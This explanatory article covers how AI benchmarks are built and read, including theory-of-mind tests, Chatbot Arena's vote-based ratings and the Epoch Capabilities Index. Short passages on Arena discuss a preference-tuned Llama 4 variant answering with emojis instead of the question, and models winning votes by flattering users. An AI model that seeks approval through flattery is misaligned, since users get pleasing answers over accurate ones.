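# Test suites for comparing AI systems and for measuring how they model the human mind

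## How a capability test suite is built, and what theory of mind means

A capability test for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of tasks researchers give a system to estimate what it can do. Each question or task is called an item. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, and a test suite combines several benchmarks, or several kinds of task, to measure one or more abilities. Most of the systems researchers now test this way are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models.

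Capability test suites have two main uses. Developers, buyers and governments use them to find out which AI system is stronger and how the strongest compare with people. Psychologists and computer scientists also use them to find out whether a system has a particular ability. One that interests them a good deal is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and will do, which psychologists call theory of mind. Psychologists were testing apes and young children for it long before language models existed.

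In both uses, testers cannot observe an ability directly. They see only right and wrong answers and have to infer the ability from them. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a benchmark score is therefore an inference, not a measurement. Anyone who judges ability from a score already holds some theory, usually unstated, of what capability is.

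### The steps of building a test

The field has few settled rules for this work. In January 2026 the United States' standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), opened a draft of good practice for public comment. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in which nine countries and the European Union take part, has since published more guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside testers who run existing tests. It does not cover writing new tests, but the order of work is largely the same for both.

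Building a test suite starts with defining the ability to be tested. NAAIMES asks for an operational definition, which states what a system must do to count as having the ability, and a note of what the definition leaves out. "Can answer graduate-level science questions" is a usable definition, but "is intelligent" is not. If the ability has parts, the tester should measure them separately, because a low total score wouldn't show which part caused it.

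The next step is to choose the items, which are a sample of the many more questions that could be asked. The writer has to decide how to draw that sample and then review the items by hand. The items must also be of the right difficulty, because a test that every system passes or every system fails cannot tell systems apart. Writers may not be good at judging difficulty in advance. In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reported results for 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The difficulty of a question for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty its author had assigned it. Models and people may find different things hard, or the labels may have been wrong for people too, and NIST leaves both possibilities open.

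The tester then sets up the harness, which is the software around a model during a test. It includes the prompts, the tools and memory the model can use, and the number of attempts it gets. A model can fail because the prompt suits it badly or because the company that serves it runs a compressed version, and a model with more computing time to reason usually does better. A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs, even with the randomness setting at zero. NAAIMES holds that all systems must be scored the same way, but that the prompts can differ if the aim is to find out what each system is capable of. Whoever tunes the prompts must use items that don't count toward the final score, or the score will partly reflect the tuning. As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five items for first experiments and 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keeping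 20–30% unseen until the end.

The scoring rule defines what counts as a correct answer. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers. Free answers are harder to mark because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Testers often use one as a judge anyway, giving it a written marking scheme and checking a sample of its marks against human ones. The rule must also specify how to score repeated attempts. Suppose a system solves a certain problem one time in five. Its average over all attempts, which measures reliability, is 20%. A rule that gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds measures whether the system can solve the problem at all, and the system will earn that credit about 67% of the time.

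A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items given to the AI system. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a score of 10% is poor or impressive. The group needs to be stated because ten physicists would score very differently from ten passers-by on the same physics questions.

Last, the tester reports how much luck could have affected the score. A system that gets 12 of 20 items right scores 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 81%. With 120 of 200 right, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. The tester should also state which kind of accuracy the interval describes. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two systems can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence that they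 differ in generalized accuracy is too weak, because estimates of generalized accuracy must also allow for luck in which questions the writers chose.

Running the same item several times reveals variation that the average hides. In the same analysis, a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results varied more from question to question on the tables, and more between runs of the same question on the arguments. Repeated runs average out random errors but not those caused by wording, because language models react to phrasing, layout and surrounding text in systematic ways. Benchmark writers usually give each question a single phrasing, as Jo and Wilson point out.

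### Reading a score

A percentage score means little by itself, so testers usually compare it with other systems' scores on the same benchmark. They can rank systems this way without agreeing on what the items measure, but the top-ranked system may still be bad at the task. Comparing its score with people's scores helps show whether it is, provided that the people and the systems were tested under similar conditions.

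A tester can also compare a score with the demands of the task. The tester rates how much of each ability an item requires, then finds the level of demand at which a system begins to fail. If a system gets a question about income tax wrong, a ranking shows only that other systems got it right. Ratings of many such items might show that the system can handle the reading and arithmetic but does not know the tax law.

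Unlike ratios of lengths or weights, the ratio between two systems' percentage scores depends on which items are in the test. Suppose system A answers 60 of 100 items correctly and system B answers 40, so A's score is 50% higher. If 100 easy items that both systems get right are added, A scores 160 of 200, or 80%, and B scores 140 of 200, or 70%. A's score is now only about 14% higher, although neither system has changed.

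Correcting for chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn, can instead widen the gap between A and B. If the original 100 items offered four options each, a guesser would get about 25 right. We would expect B's 40 correct answers from a system that knows 20 answers and guesses at the other 80, and A's 60 from a system that knows about 47. By this estimate, A knows more than twice as many answers as B. The scores show that A did better on these items, but how much more capable it is depends on the choice of items and on the theory that connects answers with ability.

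Nearly all current evaluations report a plain average, according to Jo and Wilson. This treats every item as equally informative. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. Under these models, two systems with the same percentage score can get different ability estimates, depending on which items they missed.

### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne task

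Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. The term comes from research on apes by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who proposed in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. Premack's later definition, quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001), includes both attributing states of mind to another individual and using those states to predict and explain its behaviour. A subject could attribute a mental state to another individual and still fail to use it to predict or explain what that individual does.

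Premack and Woodruff showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a man who could not reach some bananas, could not get out of a locked cage, or was shivering beside a broken heater. After each tape, the chimpanzee chose among several photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as a key for the cage. It chose correctly with some consistency, and Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that it understood what the man was trying to do. But an animal that had only learned that keys go with locks would pick the same photograph.

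The philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others, saw that a cleaner test needs a character who is mistaken. A subject can predict what a character with true beliefs will do by looking at the world, without considering the character's mind. When the character has a false belief, predictions based on that belief differ from predictions based on the facts. The false-belief task is therefore a story in which a character believes something the listener knows is untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do.

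In 1983, the developmental psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised such a task for children, using a puppet play. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted it into what became the standard version. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell them apart. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the belief question, “Where will Sally look for her marble?” The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers from their own knowledge points to the box.

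The experimenter also asks two control questions to check that the child followed the story. The reality question, about where the marble really is, identifies children who never noticed the move. They would answer "basket" to the belief question and pass for the wrong reason. The memory question, about where the marble was in the beginning, identifies children who have forgotten the start of the story. They would answer "box" because no other place comes to mind, and fail for a reason unrelated to understanding other minds.

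Of 27 children without a diagnosis, 23 answered the belief question correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of the 20 autistic children did, although all the children answered the control questions correctly. Guessing between the two containers would have been right about half the time, well above 4 out of 20, so the children who failed were answering from where the marble actually was rather than guessing. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children lack a theory of mind. Psychologists have since become less certain of this, partly because some autistic children pass the task in every study, but the task's design is still in use.

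### How a score can mislead

The control questions are an early, modest safeguard for what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test claims to measure. If the experimenters had asked only the belief question, a child with a poor memory would have looked like a child with no theory of mind. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of puzzle websites that rank their users' cleverness by how fast they finish a sudoku. They recommend comparing a benchmark with others that target the same ability, to test convergent validity, and making the tasks resemble the real setting, to raise ecological validity.

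A shortcut is a surface pattern that yields the right answer without the ability under test. For example, if the right answer in every story of a false-belief suite is the container mentioned first, a system can get a perfect score by always naming that container. Young children are unlikely to discover such a rule during one puppet play, but a language model has been trained on millions of stories and may well have learned patterns that the test's author never noticed. A suite for machines therefore needs stories in which following the pattern leads to a different answer from using the ability.

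Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a system's training data. Sally, Anne, the basket and the box appear in many textbooks and web pages, so a language model could complete the story from memory. The obvious remedy is to keep the items private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a 2026 NIST programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen beforehand. However, outsiders cannot check private items for mistakes or shortcuts as easily as public ones.

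A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, as when six systems all score between 97% and 99%. Newer language models have come close to saturating the classic false-belief stories. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a saturated test was valid or full of shortcuts.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews the conference literature to find out how well test builders deal with these problems. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened titles and abstracts for articles that introduced a new benchmark, which left 522. Of these,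 29 expert reviewers kept 445 after reading them. In a trial on 50 articles, the automatic screening kept 8 of the 9 that a human reader would have kept, as well as 2 that a human reader would have dropped.

The reviewers filled in a questionnaire on each article about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what the tasks were, how the authors scored them and what they claimed based on the scores. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their answers matched 68.1% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was only moderate, at 0.524, where 1 would be perfect. Reviewers agreed less on matters of interpretation than on facts.

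Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Of the articles, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 32.4% compared the systems with a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two systems is real or due to chance. In 40.7% of the articles, the benchmark relied at least partly on constructed tasks, which nobody would meet outside a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of a theory-of-mind benchmark in which the system reads invented conversations and answers questions about what the speakers believe.

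The figures on how authors chose their items are less reliable. In one place, the paper reports that 12.3% of articles relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items are readily available, and that another 27.0% did so in part. Elsewhere it gives 27.0% as the total. The sampling question was also among those on which the reviewers agreed least. An example in the paper shows the danger of convenience sampling. Contestants in AIME, a mathematics competition, can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A system's score on AIME problems would not predict how well it does when the numbers are large.

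The sample leaves out everything after 2024 and benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, some of which are very influential.

Bean and colleagues draw eight recommendations from the review and illustrate them by applying them to GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school math word problems. In their popular account of the study, they quote with approval a reader who told them the recommendations were in some sense "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

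| Recommendation | What it asks of the test builder | How GSM8K fares |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the test covers and excludes, and measure its parts separately | Clear definition, but no separation of reading comprehension from reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated skills, such as producing a required answer format | Items also need exact arithmetic; the authors gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark |
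| Construct a representative dataset | Sample items from the whole range of the task and check their quality | Varied items with human checks, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say what older material brings with it | All items are new |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for leaks and hold some items back | Needs a held-back set; systems score markedly lower on fresh questions of the same kind |
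| Use statistical methods | Justify the number of items and report uncertainty | Large sample and repeated runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether failures come from the ability under test or from something else | No analysis |
| Justify construct validity | Argue each step from definition to task to score | Good comparison with earlier problem sets, little on how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

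They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, that contamination has probably helped raise scores on it over the years, and that readers should be more careful when someone cites it as evidence of logical reasoning more broadly. They do not expect any benchmark to satisfy every point, since realism, cost and ease of scoring conflict. They ask authors to print the checklist as an appendix and explain each point they skipped.

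## Chatbot Arena: ranking systems by people's votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can ask two language models the same question and vote for the better answer. Its operators compute a ranking from the votes. Unlike most benchmarks, it has no fixed items or answer key. The research group LMSYS opened it in April 2023. The site later passed to a company, LMArena, which changed its name to Arena on 28 January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*.

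The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. By 21 August 2026, the ranking for text answers alone was based on more than 7.9 million votes and covered 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*. Arena has separate rankings for code, images, video and other kinds of work, and claims more than 10 million monthly users. The company makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. When it announced new funding, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with, so it has a commercial interest in companies whose models it ranks.

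### From votes to ratings

On Chatbot Arena (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a user types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them. The user can keep chatting with both before voting for one model, the other, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than marks because it is hard to get so many different people to follow one marking scheme.

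The simplest ranking would go by each model's share of wins, but that share depends on which opponents the model met. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A system with strength 6 should therefore beat one with strength 3 in two votes out of three. Rankings usually print logarithms of these strengths. A system's rating R is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant that is the same for every system. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a and putting in the ratings gives

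P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so A should win 64% of the votes. A should win 76% with a lead of 200 points and 91% with a lead of 400.

The Elo system in chess uses the same curve. Arena used Elo at first, and people still call its scores Elo. Elo ratings change a little after every game, so recent games count for more. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a fixed version of a model stays the same. Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting all the votes together because this gives better estimates.

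Here is an invented example with three systems.

| Pair | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90 | A wins 60, B wins 30 |
| B against C | 800 | B wins 600, C wins 200 |
| A against C | 7 | A wins 6, C wins 1 |

B won 630 of its 890 votes, or 71%, and A won 66 of 97, or 68%. B has the higher share of wins, even though people preferred A to B two to one, because most of B's votes came from comparisons with the weak system C. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this difference in opponents. The odds are 2 to 1 for A against B and 3 to 1 for B against C, so they should be 6 to 1 for A against C, which matches the seven votes on that pair. The strengths of A, B and C are therefore 6, 3 and 1. If we fix C's rating at 1,000, B gets 1,191 and A gets 1,311.

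Real votes never fit this neatly, so the program looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues also give less weight to each vote on a pair that the site shows often, so that those pairs don't dominate the result.

The top models' scores are close. For the week of 12–18 October 2026, ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 1,525 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1,507. By the formula, Gemini should win about 53% of votes between the two. The tenth model, at 1,494, should still win about 46% of votes against the first. The margins of error for the top two were 9 and 8 points, just small enough that their ranges don't overlap. Arena now publishes the best and worst rank each model could have, given these margins. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026)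 cites a 2026 study that found that dropping a handful of votes can change which model ranks first.

### The pool of opponents and voters

A score of 1,525 only places a model relative to the others on the site, because adding 500 points to every rating would leave every expected result the same. Similarly, indexes that combine benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, depend on their choice of tests.

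A single scale also works only if the systems can be ordered from weaker to stronger. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 votes to 40. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating, so it predicts a 50–50 split for every pair instead of the actual 60–40.

A different mix of voters can reverse a ranking even if the systems stay the same and each ranking accurately reflects its voters' preferences. Suppose 80% of programmers prefer A to B and 70% of everyone else prefers B to A. If half the voters are programmers, A wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 rating points. If only a quarter are programmers, B wins 57.5% and leads by about 53 points.

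The same voters can also change their standards. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that came up often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, because it remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for difficulty and language. It also appeared within individual voters, as far as network addresses can identify them. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Unlike choosing the better of two answers, calling both bad requires some standard for how good an answer ought to be.

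By the same study's estimate, an average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023, equivalent to a lead of about 220 points. Yet users rejected both answers about as often as before. Across the whole site, they called both bad in 19.4% of battles (Arena's term for comparisons) in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

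Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that the ranking also favours some developers. They compiled records of 2 million battles and audited 243 models from 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that had entered its own models and suspected that the site was showing them too rarely.

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the code-named models who had made them. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the attributions are approximate. By this count Meta had 27 private versions on the site and Google had 10, while academic labs had none. A developer could look at all its scores and release only the version that did best.

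This raises the published score even if all the versions are identical, because every measured score contains some luck. Suppose each version has a true rating of 1,200 and faces evenly matched opponents. The standard error, the typical size of the luck, is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. If we repeated the test many times and kept the highest score each time, the averages would be as follows.

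| Identical versions tested | Average highest score, 1,000 votes each | Average highest score, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 1,213 | 1,207 |
| 10 | 1,217 | 1,210 |
| 20 | 1,221 | 1,212 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1,214 |

Singh and colleagues found a much larger effect in their own simulation, about 50 points from 20 versions. They also tried the strategy on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

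In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. They put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table, and said it shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. They also said that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. The margins do overlap, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that kind of error.

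The main disagreement is over versions that really differ. Suppose a developer tests ten versions whose true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 1,000 votes. The highest score will be about 35 points above the average version. About 8 of those points are luck and would disappear with enough fresh votes. The other 27 reflect a real preference for that version among Arena's voters. LMArena approves of this kind of selection because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a developer who enters only one version has no such choice, so a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one.

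LMArena also denied that the practice was secret or reserved for big companies. Its earlier rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, did allow anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in its reply LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the rules had not made this clear.

Some models also appeared far more often than others. Google and OpenAI each had a model that took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily rate for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Weighting the votes can correct the ratings for this, but developers whose models appear often still have the advantage of seeing more of what users ask. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025.

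To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a small model with different amounts of it. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model of similar size when trained without Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain was specific to Arena's kind of prompt. LMArena objects that the result doesn't carry over to its ranking because a language model judged these comparisons, not people.

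Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score reflects the prompts from its time on the site, and prompts change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at other languages would have gained from staying.

Arena has since accepted some of the criticism. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), Arena promises a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Developers may still test several versions and see the results in private, with no stated limit except the site's capacity. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit and for the publication of every score. Votes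 cast after release reduce the effect of luck on the published score, but developers can still choose the version that voters like best.

### Llama 4 and the effects of style

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten their rules. Under the 2026 policy, a developer who wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version.

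In one example from Surge AI, a company that sells data for training and testing models, someone asked the tuned version the time and it produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering. Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Two careful people will often disagree when they have four buttons to choose from, and Surge AI has a commercial reason to find fault with unpaid voters. Chiang and colleagues, who ran the site, had found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of experts.

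LMSYS (2024) had already introduced a correction called style control. The program measures how long each answer is and counts its headings, bold passages and list items. It then adds the differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, which in terms of odds becomes

log-odds that A wins = gap in strength + w1 × difference in length + w2 × difference in headings + …

with similar terms for bold text and lists. The gap in strength here means the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths. The program estimates the weights, w1 and so on, from all the votes at the same time as the strengths. If longer answers tend to win no matter which model wrote them, w1 comes out positive, and the program attributes part of a wordy model's success to length.

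Suppose A writes the longer answer in 80% of its battles with B and wins 70% of those. In the other 20%, the answers are equally long and each model wins half. A then wins 66% of the votes, which gives it a lead of 115 points. The lead disappears once the formula includes length.

The same method can correct for other voter biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary single-model chats into battles, and it has counted the votes from these battles since 12 May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model the voter had just been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias.

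Style control can take away too many points from a model whose answers are longer because they explain more, since the regression doesn't distinguish useful paragraphs from padding. It also corrects only for what the program counts, and flattery is much harder to count than bold text. A model that wins votes by praising people's questions or agreeing with their opinions keeps most of those points, except where the praise makes its answers longer. Style control also doesn't help with false statements that voters fail to notice. In 2026, according to Mehr News, Arena added a separate measure of factual accuracy that picks out checkable claims from the answers and verifies them.

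### What votes show about understanding people

Votes are a weak test of theory of mind. A good answer depends on what the user knows and wants, but a model can do well by learning what most people like. It also has little chance to learn about each user, since the conversations in Chiang and colleagues' data averaged only 1.3 turns.

Understanding individual users can raise a model's rating, but a high rating doesn't show that the model understands them. Suppose that of every 100 users who ask about a slow laptop, 70 want a list of steps and 30 want a one-sentence explanation. One model always gives the list. A second guesses from the wording which answer each user wants, and is right 65% of the time. Users vote for a tie if both models give the same kind of answer, and otherwise vote for the kind they wanted. On average, the second model loses 24.5 votes by giving the short answer to users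 who want the list, and wins 19.5 by giving it to users who want it. The first model therefore gets 56% of the votes that pick a winner, without trying to tell users apart. If the second model were right 90% of the time, it would win by 27 votes to 7.

Users can vote against a model that has correctly identified what they believe. For example, a user might ask why Einstein failed mathematics at school, which he didn't. If one model identifies and corrects the mistake while the other gives a lively account of the failure, a user who is sure that Einstein failed may well vote for the second.

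Arena doesn't record what users believed before they read the answers, so nobody can check whether a model had inferred those beliefs correctly. Persuasion trials do record people's opinions before and after a conversation. In the Sally-Anne task, the experimenter knows what Sally believes, so they can mark the answer right or wrong.

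## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's existing scores on ordinary benchmarks into one number, whereas Arena has to collect new votes to rank language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the index. According to its *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects.

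*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors, so a company whose models appear in the index helped design it. Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product and has published the code.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, too soon to show a long trend. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles from 2019. Both are reasoning models, language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. A new benchmark can also be too hard to separate weaker models. Ho and colleagues' example is GPT-2, which was much more capable than the original GPT, though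 both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Schools have a similar problem when two classes take different exams. Item response theory, which grew out of educational testing, lets examiners compare those students. Here is an invented example with three models and two tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not taken |
| Q | 90% | 25% |
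| R | not taken | 75% |

P took only the easy test, R took only the hard one, and Q took both. On the easy test, P's odds of a right answer are 1 to 1 and Q's are 9 to 1, so Q's odds are nine times P's. On the hard test, Q's odds are 1 to 3 and R's are 3 to 1, so R's odds are nine times Q's. If the odds rise equally fast with ability on both tests, R's odds should be 81 times P's on either test. R would then score about 99% on the easy test, and P would score about 4% on the hard one.

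One shared model is enough here only because the example assumes that the tests are equally sharp. Real tests differ in sharpness, so the index needs many models that have each taken several benchmarks.

### The formula and the fit

The index gives every model a capability, and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope is how sharply the expected score rises with ability. The formula is

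expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Arena's ratings use the same curve, with an opponent in place of the benchmark. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI is a set of abstract puzzles.

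| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

To go from 20% to 80%, a model's odds must rise from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16. The natural logarithm of 16 is 2.77, and dividing that by each benchmark's slope gives about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates two models near its difficulty much better than WeirdML does, but it is useful over a narrower range.

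Epoch sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale, because predictions stay the same if the same number of points is added to every capability and difficulty, as with Arena's ratings, or if all capabilities and difficulties are doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues had used WinoGrande as the reference point, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 on their scale. The ratio of two ECI values is meaningless because it would change with the choice of reference points.

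For the original version, a program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, since such models do little to connect the benchmarks.

The current version is Bayesian. It estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single value. A model's published ECI is the average of its range, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

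This method also needs an assumption about how far actual scores stray from expected ones. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1, and sets its spread as follows:

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Each benchmark has its own noise value. If that value is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points for a model that should score 50%, 6 points for one that should score 90%, and 2 points for one that should score 99%. A 10-point miss is therefore ordinary in the middle of the scale and very unlikely at the top. The beta distribution never produces exactly 0 or 1, so the program changes scores of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%.

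A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation, which adjusts for factors such as the score expected from guessing. A score of 0% shows that a model is well below a benchmark's difficulty, but not how far below. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones.

Epoch calculates the index from benchmark scores alone. The calculation does not use a model's release date, its developer or the amount of computing power that went into it, so the rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

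Unlike most uses of item response theory, the index treats a whole benchmark as one item. Ho and colleagues made this choice because results on individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

### One ability or several

A single number can summarise many benchmarks only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. For benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, it was 0.79, and for benchmarks in different categories it was 0.68. (The write-up also gives the number of benchmarks as 15, and in one place it swaps the two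 category figures.)

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Epoch makes this point and adds that benchmarks covering only recent models may agree less.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis instead, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then further sums that account for what is left. The first sum, or component, explained about half the variation. Its listed weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it looks like general capability. But many scores were missing, and the analysis filled the gaps using the five most similar models, which may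 have made the data look tidier than they are.

The second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out long tasks with software and worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images.

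Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why one component dominates. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. It takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models equally good at mathematics.

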